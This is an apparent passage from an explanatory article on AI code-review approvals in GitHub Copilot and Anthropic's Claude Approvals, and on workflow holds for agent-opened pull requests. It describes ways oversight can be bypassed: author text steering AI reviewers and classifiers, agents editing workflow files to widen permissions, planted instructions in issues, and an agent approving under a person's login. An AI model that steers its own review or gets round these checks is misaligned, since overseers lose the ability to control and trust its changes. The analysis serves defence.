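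Ruth can then ask Copilot for another review, or administrators can set it to review every new push. She can also have the cloud agent fix the problems Copilot raised in the same pull request. This is useful when the objections are correct, but it also gives a faulty change several chances to be approved. Suppose Copilot would approve a particular faulty change one time in ten. If each review were independent, the chance of at least one approval in five reviews would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The real figure may be lower, since Copilot is likely to notice the same fault again. A human reviewer can also give in after several rounds, but Daniel would probably remember why he had objected.

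In November, GitHub began letting programs manage the reviewer's settings (*Copilot code review*, 2026). An enterprise can turn code review on or off, an organization can also set how thorough reviews are by default, and a repository's administrators can decide whether reviews use the team's custom instructions. The announcement does not list the approval setting among those a program can read or change, so a company with several hundred repositories may have to check settings pages to find out where Copilot can approve pull requests.

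The same update added fields that identify Copilot's reviews, so a script can at least afterwards list every merge that depended on a Copilot approval. Manji could not do this from GitHub's records at Bashi, where an agent's approvals appeared under a person's name.

### What Copilot reads, and who can influence it

Copilot code review skips log files, SVG images and dependency management files such as package.json, which lists the outside packages that a program uses. An attacker may have to change such a file to add a malicious package. In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, a German commentary on the new feature, Cornelißen (2026) points out that GitHub doesn't specify whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changes only such files. Cornelißen suggests trying this in a test repository and keeping dependency files out of the paths that Copilot may approve. Since November,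 Copilot's overview comment has listed the files it skipped and why, but nobody has to read that list before merging.

In August 2026, GitHub removed the limit that had stopped Copilot from reviewing pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 changed lines. GitHub's description of the approval feature doesn't mention a size limit for approvals. GitHub warns in its application card that Copilot may miss problems "especially where changes are large or complex", which are also the changes a busy colleague is most likely to put off reading.

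A developer can influence the reviewer through the change itself. Teams can write instructions for Copilot in files such as copilot-instructions.md or AGENTS.md, and Copilot reads them from the branch under review, so a team can try out new instructions before merging them. But if Copilot's approval counts, Ruth can add the sentence "Rounding tax on each line is correct here" in the same pull request as her faulty tax fix, and Copilot will read it while reviewing the fix. Cursor's Approval Agent avoids this problem by reading its policies from the branch the change would merge into.

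Even if Ruth means no harm, if she gives the cloud agent the same mistaken explanation, the agent may put it in an instruction file or in the pull request's description, which Copilot's reviewer also reads. Administrators can turn off custom instructions for reviews, but they then lose any useful guidance in the files. They can also exclude the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve, but this protects the team only if GitHub refuses to count Copilot's approval of any change that includes an excluded file.

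The person who requests a review can choose how thorough it is. GitHub offers a quick level, Lite, and a more expensive one, Balanced, which became the default on 28 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). In November GitHub changed Balanced to use three reviewer models and another that combines their findings. A level chosen for a single request overrides the repository's default, and GitHub does not describe a minimum level for an approval to count. If there is none, Ruth can choose Lite for a change that her administrators wanted Copilot to study more carefully.

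### When Copilot writes the change and approves it

Suppose Ruth's repository requires one approval, and its administrators have allowed Copilot to approve any file. If she asks Copilot's cloud agent for the tax fix, her own approval won't count, because she requested the change. In May 2026 GitHub told developers that "someone else" had to approve, and by September it had changed this to "another reviewer". Neither wording specifies a person, so the instructions leave open whether Copilot code review can supply the missing approval.

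The ordinary ban on self-approval probably doesn't help either. Copilot reviews through an account named copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]. If GitHub keeps this account for reviews, as the name suggests, the cloud agent's pull requests have a different author. GitHub clearly expects Copilot to review those pull requests, because its overview of Copilot code review describes how it bills for such reviews. The overview's description of approvals makes no exception for them.

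According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot's reviewer began giving the cloud agent's pull requests a full automatic review in late August, instead of the limited one they had received before. The same update allowed automatic reviews of pull requests from other bots, if an organization lets people without a Copilot license use the reviewer and pays for the reviews itself.

With automatic reviews on, the tax fix could go through as follows:

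1. The cloud agent writes the fix, opens a draft pull request and asks Ruth to review it.
2. Ruth marks the draft as ready, which starts Copilot's automatic review.
3. Copilot approves the fix, and GitHub counts the approval.
4. Ruth allows the tests to run, they pass, and she merges.

Ruth has taken part, but these steps don't require her to read the code, and Daniel may not know that the pull request exists. Under GitHub's documented rules, then, the merge can happen without a second person. But the documentation doesn't describe this exact case, and GitHub could have an unpublished rule against it. An administrator can check by having the cloud agent make a harmless change in a test repository with these settings.

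The documentation doesn't show that a change could be merged without any human involvement. In April, when GitHub last described the cloud agent's limits in detail, a person still had to mark its draft pull requests as ready for review.

Oddly, GitHub ignores Ruth's approval because of the requester rule but counts Copilot's, even though Ruth at least knows what she asked for and may have tried the program with a few invoices. Before September, she would have had to go to Daniel for approval under the same rule.

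Requiring more approvals makes Daniel's approval necessary again. The table shows how many approvals a repository must require if Copilot is the only bot that can approve and nobody may bypass the rule.

| Who opens the pull request | Approvals available without a second person | Required approvals that guarantee a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, whether she or an agent wrote the code | Copilot's | 2 |
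| Copilot's cloud agent, at Ruth's request | Copilot's | 2 |
| Another company's agent with a bot identity, at Ruth's request | Ruth's and Copilot's | 3 |

A team that already requires two approvals may lose some protection without noticing, because a change by Ruth that used to need approval from two colleagues can now pass with approval from one colleague and Copilot. The same setting helps a team of two, which could not require two approvals before. Daniel can now give one approval and Copilot the other, so every change has Daniel's approval and a review by Copilot.

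### Code owners and named teams

A team that wants Copilot's approvals to count, but not be enough on their own, can also require approval from a code owner. GitHub says that Copilot's approval satisfies the rule on required approvals, but doesn't say whether it can also satisfy the separate rule on code owners.

Copilot's approval probably can't satisfy a rule that requires review from a code owner. GitHub's page on code owners defines them as users or teams with write access and mentions neither apps nor Copilot. In *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, 0gajun reported trying and failing to list an app as an owner, and a reply on behalf of GitHub confirmed that this wasn't supported. Other customers kept asking for the feature for years. Some said that being able to add a bot to a team would be enough, which suggests that bots couldn't join teams and that Copilot couldn't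 satisfy a rule requiring approval from a named team either. However, the thread predates Copilot's approvals, and GitHub could have made an exception for its own reviewer.

A code-owner requirement does not guarantee that a person approves, because a machine user is a user account and a team can list it as an owner. One participant in the thread complained that the ban on apps was preventing their company from retiring its old service accounts.

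There may be another gap if Ruth is a code owner of the tax code. When she asks the cloud agent to change that code, GitHub doesn't count her approval toward the required number, but its instructions don't specify whether her approval still satisfies the code-owner rule. If it does, Ruth can satisfy that rule, Copilot can supply the one required approval, and the fix can again go through without Daniel. A team can avoid depending on the answer by requiring two approvals, or by listing as code owners only people who don't give the agent work there.

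### Whether these approvals should count

The main argument for counting Copilot's approvals is that people are slow to review small changes. Cornelißen gives the example of a team spread over three continents that waits a day to have a single line approved. According to GitHub's instructions, a Copilot review usually takes under 30 seconds. GitHub estimates that a Balanced review costs between $0.25 and $5 in AI credits, which is far less than an hour of a developer's time.

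Most of the benefit is available without counting Copilot's approval, because its comments and assessment appear either way. Ruth can correct her mistakes before Daniel looks, and his review may then take less time. She still has to wait for him, though. Whether that wait is worthwhile depends on the change, so the limit by file path is the most useful part of GitHub's design. Daniel is unlikely to notice anything Copilot misses in a spelling correction to a help page, but he may well know more than Copilot about how the company's customers have to round sales tax.

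Cornelißen also has one-person projects in mind, and considers a Copilot review better than turning off or bypassing required approvals. A solo developer could ask Copilot for comments with the requirement off, but she might forget. Requiring Copilot's approval makes the review a condition of merging.

Copilot's approval is less useful for routine dependency updates than it seems, because these updates often change only the dependency files that Copilot doesn't review. Cornelißen describes a bot that opens thirty pull requests a week until somebody starts approving them without reading, and argues that a machine that looks at the changes would be better. When Copilot skips the changed files, though, its approval is worth no more than that person's. The team would learn more from a test that installs the new version and runs the program.

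Cornelißen, by contrast, argues that a rule requiring one approval checks only the number of approvals, not whether a second person has looked at the change. Many companies adopted the rule to keep a promise in a certification, a customer contract or a policy on separating duties. If the promise refers to "a second person", turning on Copilot's approvals breaks it, even though GitHub still shows that the change met every requirement. Turning them on creates the same problem for SLSA's two-party rule, which counts only humans. Companies that need a particular number of people to approve a change can set that number in a policy file read by a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Approvals.

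The approval count never guaranteed that a person had approved the change. GitHub was already counting approvals by Actions jobs in 2022, and machine users can approve too. An approval from Copilot is also easier to identify than one from an agent using Daniel's login, and an administrator has to turn the feature on deliberately. These are good reasons not to treat it as a new kind of deception. But a company's auditor or customer may still expect a second person to review changes, and Cornelißen is right that the company should then settle with them whether Copilot's approval is enough before turning the feature on.

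There is also little evidence of how reliable Copilot's approvals are. GitHub's announcement and its documentation on Copilot code review give no figures for how often Copilot approves a faulty change. The documentation advises developers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, though the same page explains how Copilot's approval can replace one. In 2025, GitHub listed decisions that depend on knowing a product and its users among the parts of review that people should handle. How to round sales tax on an invoice is such a decision.

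Since November, GitHub has let users report that they disagree with an approval assessment, but its announcements have not included the results. GitHub has also added an "addressed rate" to the usage data it offers companies. Judging by its name, this measures how often developers act on review comments. A high rate would suggest that the comments are useful, but it would not show whether the changes Copilot approved were sound.

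No company publishes an error rate for its human reviewers either, and some reviewers approve changes without reading them. But a team knows something about Daniel from working with him, and his mistakes affect one team. A weakness in Copilot's reviewer could affect every repository that counts its approvals.

A team can gather its own evidence before deciding whether Copilot's approvals should count, because Copilot still gives an assessment on every pull request it reviews when approvals are off. The team can compare those assessments with its reviewers' decisions for a few months, looking especially at changes that Copilot assessed as ready but that a person rejected or that later caused a fault. It should count pull requests by the cloud agent separately, because Copilot may be worse at finding mistakes in code that a similar model wrote.

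GitHub had reason to be careful with the defaults. When its Code Quality product became generally available in July 2026, enabling it also made Copilot review every pull request to the main branch. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice. GitHub withdrew the automatic reviews in August (GitHub, 2026), less than a month before it introduced Copilot approvals.

Some organizations had already told their developers not to substitute Copilot's review for a colleague's. An August 2026 guide for a team at Britain's Ministry of Justice states that Copilot's reviews don't replace human ones and that every pull request must follow the existing approval process. If an administrator there turned on Copilot's approvals, a change that only Copilot had approved could meet the repository's merge requirements but violate the team's policy.

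## Claude Approvals: a policy file that sets how many people a change needs

The Ministry of Justice team's rule that people must review every pull request appears only in a guide, and GitHub doesn't enforce it. GitHub's own setting for the required number of approvals applies to a whole branch, so a corrected typo needs as many approvals as a change to billing code. With Anthropic's Claude Approvals, a team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code, and the product checks pull requests against that file.

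Anthropic released Claude Approvals as a public beta on 23 November 2026, as one of three agents in a product called Claude Ship. The other two are Code Review, which looks for bugs, and PR Steward, which pushes fixes for failing tests and reviewers' comments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the beta is open only to organizations on its Team and Enterprise plans that use GitHub's cloud service. Organizations can't use it if they have Anthropic keep none of their data, need its settings for US health records, or manage their own encryption keys, and these include some of the companies with the most reason to control their code changes.

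Approvals works on top of GitHub's merge gate. It can't waive a condition that GitHub enforces, but it can help meet one, because Claude can submit an approving review that GitHub may count.

### The policy file

The policy is a list of rules in a file named .claude/approvals.yml. Ruth's company might write this one:

```
version: 1
mode: enforce
rules:
  - purpose: "Tests change often and never reach customers."
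    paths: ["tests/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
  - purpose: "Billing mistakes end up on invoices."
    paths: ["billing/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
  - purpose: "Agents follow whatever these files say."
    paths: ["AGENTS.md", "CLAUDE.md"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

The purpose line explains a rule to human readers, and the paths line selects the files the rule covers. The verdict sets what Claude may do (approve, comment or block) and the number of "seats", or people the change needs.

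*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) states that an author with write access fills a seat without having to approve anything. On Ruth's own pull request, two seats therefore mean Ruth and one colleague. For teams that want a real second reader, *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) suggests the longer form in the last rule, which accepts only a person who isn't an author.

A rule can also have a condition, which can use facts about the pull request, such as the number of changed lines, the author or the target branch. It can also use the output of a classifier, a model that assesses, for example, how risky the change is. A condition can't use test results, so a team still has to make its tests a separate required check in GitHub.

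If several rules apply to a pull request, the strictest one governs all of it. For example, if Ruth changes a test and the tax code together, the billing rule applies to both, so Claude may only comment and the change needs two people. This stops an agent from bundling a billing change with a test to get it approved under the less strict rule. According to Cornelißen, Claude also won't approve a change to any file that no rule covers.

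A general rule added for safety can surprise a team for the same reason. If Ruth's company added a rule covering every file and set Claude to comment, Claude could no longer approve tests either.

Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, usually main, so Ruth can't loosen a rule and benefit from it in the same pull request.

### Who must approve a test, a billing change and an instruction file

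The table below applies this policy to three changes. It assumes that the administrators have made the Claude Approvals check compulsory and that GitHub itself requires one approval. The last column assumes that Ruth had an agent open the pull request under a bot identity, which can't fill a seat because seats are for people.

| Change | Ruth opens the pull request | A bot opens it for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
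| A file in the tests folder | Nobody else has to approve. Claude can give GitHub's one approval | One person, who can be Ruth |
| The sales-tax fix in the billing folder | One colleague, such as Daniel | Two people, one of whom can be Ruth |
| AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents their standing instructions | One colleague, such as Daniel | One person who isn't an author, possibly Ruth |

The billing rule guarantees that a second person is involved in both columns. When Ruth is the author, somebody else has to fill the second seat, and when a bot is the author, two people have to fill the seats. Two seats are therefore enough with Approvals, whereas with GitHub's own count, the number of approvals needed to guarantee a second person depends on which account opened the pull request.

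The rule for AGENTS.md may be less strict than it looks. It excludes the author, but if the author is a bot, it may exclude only the bot. Ruth could then approve, on her own, a change to the instructions that she had asked an agent to make. However, the rule uses a fact called "authors", in the plural, so it may also exclude people named as co-authors of the commits, as Ruth often would be. A team can test this with a harmless change, or avoid the question by requiring two seats.

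Approvals would presumably also accept an approval that an agent submitted through Daniel's login, as GitHub did with Manji's at Bashi.

### When the check blocks a merge

Approvals reports its decision as a check on the pull request, with a title that shows what is missing, such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". The check blocks merging only if an administrator has made it a required check in GitHub. Otherwise, people can still merge the pull request as long as it meets GitHub's own conditions.

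Anthropic recommends starting in observe mode, in which Approvals shows what the policy would decide but approves nothing. Its product page, *Claude Ship*, suggests enforcing the policy and requiring the check once the decisions match those of the team's reviewers. This is a sensible trial, but it tests only whether the policy agrees with the reviewers. If they tend to approve small changes without reading them, a policy that matches their decisions is no safer.

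Observe mode has side effects, as ryanvale (2026) points out in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post on a Taiwanese technology forum. The check usually finishes as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass, so a developer may wrongly think that somebody reviewed the change. A team that leaves out the mode line gets enforcement. Anthropic charges for the models that the policy runs in either mode, so switching back to observe mode doesn't stop the charges.

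The policy file can also switch off reviews that a team already had. According to ryanvale, if the policy covers every file in a pull request, the automatic Code Review usually stops unless a matching rule mentions it. Anthropic's example policy includes a line to keep those reviews. The policy for Ruth's company has no such line, so the company would probably lose automatic reviews of its tests, billing code and instruction files if it adopted the policy. A team that wants to try this cautiously should confirm that reviews still run after it merges the file.

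Pull requests into branches other than the default one usually get no check. The policy therefore normally wouldn't apply to merges into working branches, like the seven at Bashi, until someone opened a pull request to merge the combined change into main.

Once an organization meets the prerequisites, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn Approvals on. Only an owner of the organization's Claude account can turn it off everywhere. Changes to the policy file need a person, but ryanvale reports that this person can be the author, at least in observe mode. Ruth might then loosen the billing rule in one pull request and use the looser version in the next. The company could prevent this with a rule that requires two seats for any change to the .claude folder.

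### How a change can merge with nobody but its author looking

Anthropic warns in its documentation that a pull request can merge when only its author has seen it. The tests rule in the example policy has three of the causes of this problem.

If the policy requires one person, Ruth meets that requirement by opening the pull request. The rule then lets Claude approve the change, and if GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. The rule doesn't require or start a Code Review, so Claude's approval can appear on a change that nothing has examined. An auditor who saw the approval in GitHub's record would reasonably assume that Claude had at least looked for bugs.

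Adding a condition that lets Claude approve only after Code Review passes fixes the missing review. If Ruth's company also turned on automatic merging, her change would enter main as soon as the required checks passed. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic warns against combining unreviewed approvals with automatic merging or a merge queue, because changes then merge without anyone having read them.

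Under a rule with no seats, a pull request opened by a bot can merge without anyone having looked at it, not even the person who asked for it. Some teams may want that for a nightly job that updates a list of postcodes, but they should choose it deliberately and limit the file paths the rule covers.

These settings can be risky even for tests, which customers never run, because later changes have to pass them. Ruth could, on her own, merge a test that expects her mistaken rounding, and her faulty fix would then pass. The policy still requires Daniel for the fix, but he may trust a passing test that he has never seen.

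Claude's approval can also get around GitHub's requester rule. If Copilot's cloud agent opened the pull request, GitHub would ignore Ruth's approval, but that approval could presumably still fill the policy's one seat while Claude's met GitHub's requirement. Only the billing rule, which has two seats, would reliably bring in Daniel.

### Classifiers and the author's words

A policy that uses a classifier can be more precise than one that uses only file paths. For example, a billing folder may contain both the function that rounds tax and a comment about it, and a classifier can rate a change to the comment as less risky. Teams can also write their own classifiers.

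The pull request's author writes part of what the model reads, which is a weakness. Mawer quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that this text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so reduce the number of people who must approve the pull request. As with Copilot's reviewer, an honest but mistaken description from Ruth may be enough to cause this.

Anthropic's remedy is to require a person's approval "in a rule that reads no classifier" for any path that matters. This works because the strictest rule applies. If one rule always requires two people to approve changes to billing code, a second rule that requires one person when the classifier returns "low risk" has no effect there. Ruth can't get below the number her colleagues set, however she describes the change.

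### Mawer's objection to the permissive starter policy

Mawer considers the design sound and objects mainly to the first starter policy in Anthropic's setup instructions. That policy lets Claude approve a change and reduces the requirement to one person whenever Code Review passes. The change's author counts as that person, so the author and Claude can merge almost anything without anyone else's approval.

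Mawer tested this policy against a real repository. Almost every change that edited an agent's instructions, an outside dependency or an automated workflow could have merged without anyone but its author looking at it.

The result comes from a single repository, but other repositories would probably give a similar result because it follows so directly from the policy's wording. It measures what the policy permits but not how many harmful changes Code Review would have caught, which determines how dangerous the policy is in practice. Anthropic also doesn't present this policy as the only way to start. The example in its main documentation requires two people on every change and allows no approvals by Claude, which is about as strict as Approvals gets by default.

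The kinds of file in Mawer's result matter because a few lines in any of them can have effects well beyond that file. For example, a sentence in AGENTS.md can affect every change an agent makes afterwards, so Ruth's mistaken rule about rounding would spread from one fix to all later work on invoices.

Approvals always requires a person's approval for changes to a short list of files, regardless of the policy. The list includes policy files, classifier definitions, the CODEOWNERS file and the main REVIEW.md, which sets what Code Review looks for. It also includes some Git settings, symbolic links (files that point to other files) and references to other repositories. It does not include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or the .github folder, which holds GitHub workflows. In its documentation, Anthropic tells teams not to rely on anything outside the list being protected.

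The same product's /ship command gives some of these files more protection. It commits a developer's pending changes, opens a pull request under the developer's name and works on whatever blocks it. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command refuses to commit changes to CLAUDE.md, REVIEW.md or anything in the .claude and .github folders, because such files can set rules. The developer has to commit those changes by hand. Anthropic evidently recognizes the risk, and it is hard to see why a policy that lets Claude approve changes shouldn't protect the same files by default. Until it does, a team has to write those rules itself or use GitHub's rules for sensitive paths.

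Mawer proposes that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. If a classifier mislabels a change as affecting the login system and adds the security team, the team loses a little time. But if it mislabels a change as routine and removes the only reviewer, a fault can reach customers.

A classifier that may only add reviewers can still miss a dangerous change. Mawer's rule relies on facts that a model can't misjudge, and it guarantees that such a change gets at least the number of people the team set for that path. The protection depends on that number. If it is one and the author counts toward it, a classifier that fails to call in the security team leaves Ruth on her own, just as one that dismissed Daniel would.

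The rule also reduces much of the time that Approvals could save. Mawer would still have a person other than the author review changes to code, dependencies, workflows and agent instructions, which leaves mostly documentation and similar files for Claude to approve. A team that follows this advice keeps the review it already had, defined more exactly, except that people no longer have to review the smallest changes.

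### Anthropic's reasons and its own figures

Anthropic justifies the product by arguing that people's attention is now scarcer than code. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026), the company reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main repository in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 a day is far more than people could read line by line.

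At that volume, Anthropic found that its systems for storing, building and testing code had become the bottleneck. Its automated tests alone needed about 25 million copies of the code a day. Anthropic replaced Git, the standard software for tracking changes, with its own system, Scion, and built a review tool called Antique. According to Willison, change requests in Antique had almost entirely replaced pull requests in that repository by mid-July. Since Claude Approvals works only on GitHub pull requests, Anthropic can't be using it for most changes there.

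The Claude Code team has a separate repository and still uses pull requests. Wang (2026), writing with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, possibly the author, without causing more faults.

Much of the testing and review now happens before the pull request opens. Claude runs the tests on its own change, and a second agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reviews it. After the pull request opens, the required tests run, several agents look for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

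A classifier then determines whether the change needs zero, one or two human reviewers, though changes to some paths always need at least one. This breaks Mawer's rule, because a model's output can remove reviewers. The team relies on later safeguards to limit the damage: a merge queue runs the tests again, Anthropic's employees use new features first, and engineers can quickly switch off a feature that causes trouble. Ruth's company may not have these safeguards. If its invoices go out the night after a merge, switching off the new code the next morning won't recall them.

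Anthropic reports that the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but they are relevant because recklessly cutting human review would probably have raised that share.

These figures are less reassuring about the total number of faults. If merges doubled and the share that were reverted fell by 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed, and probably many that engineers fixed with a new change or by switching off a feature. Agents may have split work into smaller pull requests, which would increase the number of merges and could lower the share that went wrong.

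The figures also don't isolate the effect of fewer human approvals, because the team was improving its tests, its automated reviewers and its ability to undo mistakes, and Anthropic released several new models in those months. All of this happened before Claude Approvals went on sale. A customer who adopts only the policy file adopts one part of that process.

Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. For many faults that is right. A correctly written test finds a wrong total more reliably than Daniel does by reading the diff. But Wang says code review has a second purpose, which is to spread knowledge of the code through the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps the whole codebase in mind. It also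 mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Daniel could not have followed fifty rounds, but if he never sees the code that handles tax, he won't learn how it works.

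## Holding automated workflows until a person allows them

The approval rules described so far, including those in Claude Approvals, control only the merge. A project's automated tests usually run as soon as somebody opens a pull request, and they run the code in the change. If an agent has added harmful code to Ruth's tax fix, that code can do damage during the tests, before Daniel can reject it.

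### What a test run can reach

A typical GitHub workflow downloads the code in the pull request, installs the packages it needs, builds the program and runs the tests. Socket, which sells tools for securing software dependencies, explains that any one of these steps may run an attacker's code, even if the workflow file comes from a trusted branch.

The damage the code can do depends on what the workflow can access. A job's GITHUB_TOKEN may let the code write to the repository until the job finishes, which GitHub says takes at most six hours on its own machines. Teams also give workflows secrets, such as the password to a cloud account or to the registry where they publish packages. A stolen password keeps working until somebody replaces it, even if the run is cancelled.

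The agent can cause harm without being malicious. It might install a package that an attacker has tampered with, follow instructions that a stranger put in a bug report, or make a mistake. For example, if the test workflow holds a password for the live invoicing system, a badly written test of the tax fix could send invoices to real customers.

### Copilot waits for a click

In April 2025, GitHub stopped Copilot's activity from starting workflows automatically (GitHub, 2025). GitHub now treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). Workflows don't run until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request page. Approval is still required by default. If nobody approves a run within 30 days, GitHub deletes it.

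Ruth can allow the workflows to run herself, even though she asked for the change. GitHub's requester rule applies only to merge approvals, so the hold guarantees at most one person's attention.

GitHub introduced the hold in 2021 for pull requests from first-time contributors, after people had used its machines to mine cryptocurrency (GitHub, 2021). A collaborator had to approve the workflows before they ran. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and workflows on their pull requests ordinarily get a read-only token and no secrets. Copilot works on a branch of the repository itself, and once someone approves its workflows, its code apparently runs with whatever permissions and secrets those workflows normally have. Carelessly approving workflows on Copilot's pull request can therefore do more damage than doing so on an outsider's.

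GitHub advises reviewers to read the proposed changes before allowing workflows to run, and to be especially alert to edits in the .github/workflows/ folder. An ordinary pull request workflow uses the pull request's version of the workflow file, so an agent's edit to that file takes effect in the run the reviewer is about to allow. The edit might give the workflow's token more permissions or pass a secret to a new step. Requiring a code owner's approval for changes to the folder doesn't prevent this, because that rule applies only when the pull request is merged.

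In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests by agents, or about 7%, changed the configuration files of automated testing and deployment services. Nearly all the edits were to GitHub Actions files. Test runs succeeded about as often on these pull requests as on the others (75.6% and 74.9%). This suggests that the edits don't often break configurations, but it doesn't show that they are secure, since a workflow that leaks a password can still finish successfully.

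In the other 93% of pull requests, the reviewer still has to look at test files, build scripts and the list of packages to install. This takes a few seconds for Ruth's four-line fix, but for a thousand-line change it is close to a full code review.

### What the hold costs, and how to remove it

Copilot can run tests in its own temporary environment before it opens a pull request, but not tests that need secrets it doesn't have. GitHub tells companies they can keep data from the agent by storing it as GitHub Actions secrets. A test that logs in to the company's payment provider, for example, may therefore run for the first time in the workflow. If it fails, the failure isn't visible to Ruth or available to the agent until somebody clicks the button. When Copilot pushes a correction, the new run also waits for approval, so a change that takes three attempts needs three clicks.

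Developers complained about having to approve Copilot's workflows. One asked why Copilot still counted as a newcomer in a repository that had already merged its earlier work, and why every revision needed another click. At the time, the suggested remedies were to relax the approval requirement for all outside contributors or to start the tests in a way that avoided it. Either could expose a repository to more risk than letting Copilot's workflows run without approval.

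In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that removes the hold for Copilot alone, acknowledging that the hold delayed test results. Only a repository's administrators can change the setting, and GitHub warns beside it that unreviewed code could "gain write access to your repository or access your GitHub Actions secrets". With the hold off, the code that the agent writes for Ruth may run with the company's passwords before anybody has read it. Daniel still has to approve the merge, but the code could have leaked the passwords by then.

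GitHub advises enterprises to tell repository administrators in advance which setting they prefer, since those administrators can turn the hold off.

### Which agents have to wait

Whether a workflow waits depends largely on the identity that opens the pull request, as does who may approve the merge.

| How the agent opens the pull request | Do workflows wait by default? |
|---|---|
| As Copilot cloud agent, including in automations | Yes |
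| As Claude or Codex, started through GitHub | Probably |
| From a GitHub Actions job, with GITHUB_TOKEN | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Through a vendor's own GitHub App, such as Cursor's | Apparently not |
| With the login or token of a developer who has write access | No |

Workflows on pull requests from Copilot automations wait for a person to allow them, even though GitHub attributes those pull requests to a person. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, that person is the automation's creator, who can't approve the pull requests. The creator can presumably still start the workflows, because anyone with write access can.

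GitHub says that Claude and Codex, when developers start them through GitHub, have the same "security protections, mitigations, and limitations" as Copilot. These should include the workflow hold, and perhaps the requester rule, but GitHub doesn't name either.

Tests used to not run at all on pull requests opened by GitHub Actions jobs, so a team could accidentally merge an untested change. In June 2026, GitHub began letting workflows run on these pull requests after a person approves them (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). But GitHub also tells developers that they can avoid the wait by opening the pull request with a personal access token or a GitHub App's token instead. Developers can therefore often avoid the hold themselves for agents other than Copilot, for which an administrator has to remove it.

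Cursor's agents, which use either a GitHub App or a developer's authorization, therefore probably don't wait for approval to run workflows. The sessions that used Manji's login at Bashi wouldn't have waited either, because anyone with write access can start workflows by default. At companies that use such agents, a careful policy for Copilot may cover only a small part of the code that agents write.

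### Workflows that start another way

Some workflows need privileges. Labeling a stranger's pull request or posting test results on it, for example, requires a token that can write to the repository. GitHub provides a trigger called pull_request_target for this. It uses the workflow file from a trusted branch, so the workflow ordinarily doesn't wait for approval, and it gives the workflow access to the repository's secrets. This is dangerous if the workflow downloads and runs the stranger's code.

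In May 2026, an attacker exploited a workflow of this kind at TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building web applications. The attacker opened a pull request, which nobody had to approve or merge for the attack to work. A privileged workflow ran code from the pull request, and that code altered files in a shared cache, which workflows use to avoid downloading the same files repeatedly. The project's release workflow later used the altered files, which let the attacker publish packages as TanStack, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026).

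Within six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed it. An outside researcher noticed within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. TanStack marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, and the package registry removed them that evening.

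The next month, GitHub restricted both the shared cache and the downloading of strangers' code in privileged workflows. The announcements don't mention TanStack, but the changes address the same weaknesses.

The same danger arises when a team runs a coding agent inside a workflow that starts whenever somebody opens an issue or writes a comment. A stranger then doesn't need to submit code, because the agent may follow instructions in the issue or comment while it has access to the workflow's token. The hold on Copilot's pull requests doesn't prevent this, since the agent runs before any pull request exists.

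*GHAgentCI* (2026) examined the safeguards in 9,265 workflows that run coding agents. Of those that start from an issue or comment, 85% limit who can start them, but only 19% specify the token's permissions. The rest use the repository's default, which may be read-only, so the 19% figure doesn't measure how many are unsafe. The 327 workflows that use pull_request_target are more worrying, because only 55% limit who can start them. Copilot's own automations ignore events triggered by people without write access, unless the automation's creator chooses otherwise.

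### Giving workflows less to steal

A team can also limit the harm from a careless approval by restricting what its workflows can do. Ruth's tests only need to read the code, so her team can give them a read-only token. According to GitHub, workflows on Dependabot's pull requests start with a read-only token and no access to secrets, so a team can test routine updates without giving unreviewed code anything valuable.

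Making the workflow token read-only by default doesn't fully protect a team from Copilot, because Copilot's pull request can edit the workflow file to give the token more permissions. Secrets are safer in a protected environment, which is a named group of secrets whose access conditions administrators set outside the workflow file. For example, administrators can allow only workflows running on the main branch to use the password for publishing a release.

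In December 2025, GitHub changed how it checks that condition, as it had announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). It now checks the version of the code that the workflow is running on, rather than the name of the branch to be merged. Workflows that test an ordinary pull request run on a temporary merged version, so they can't use secrets that administrators have reserved for main, even if the agent has edited the workflow file.

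Teams that need both untrusted code and privileges in the same process can split the work into two workflows, which GitHub has supported since 2020 (GitHub, 2020). The first runs the tests without secrets, and the second uses a trusted workflow file to read the results and post a comment. This is safe only if the second workflow treats everything it receives from the first as data and never runs it.

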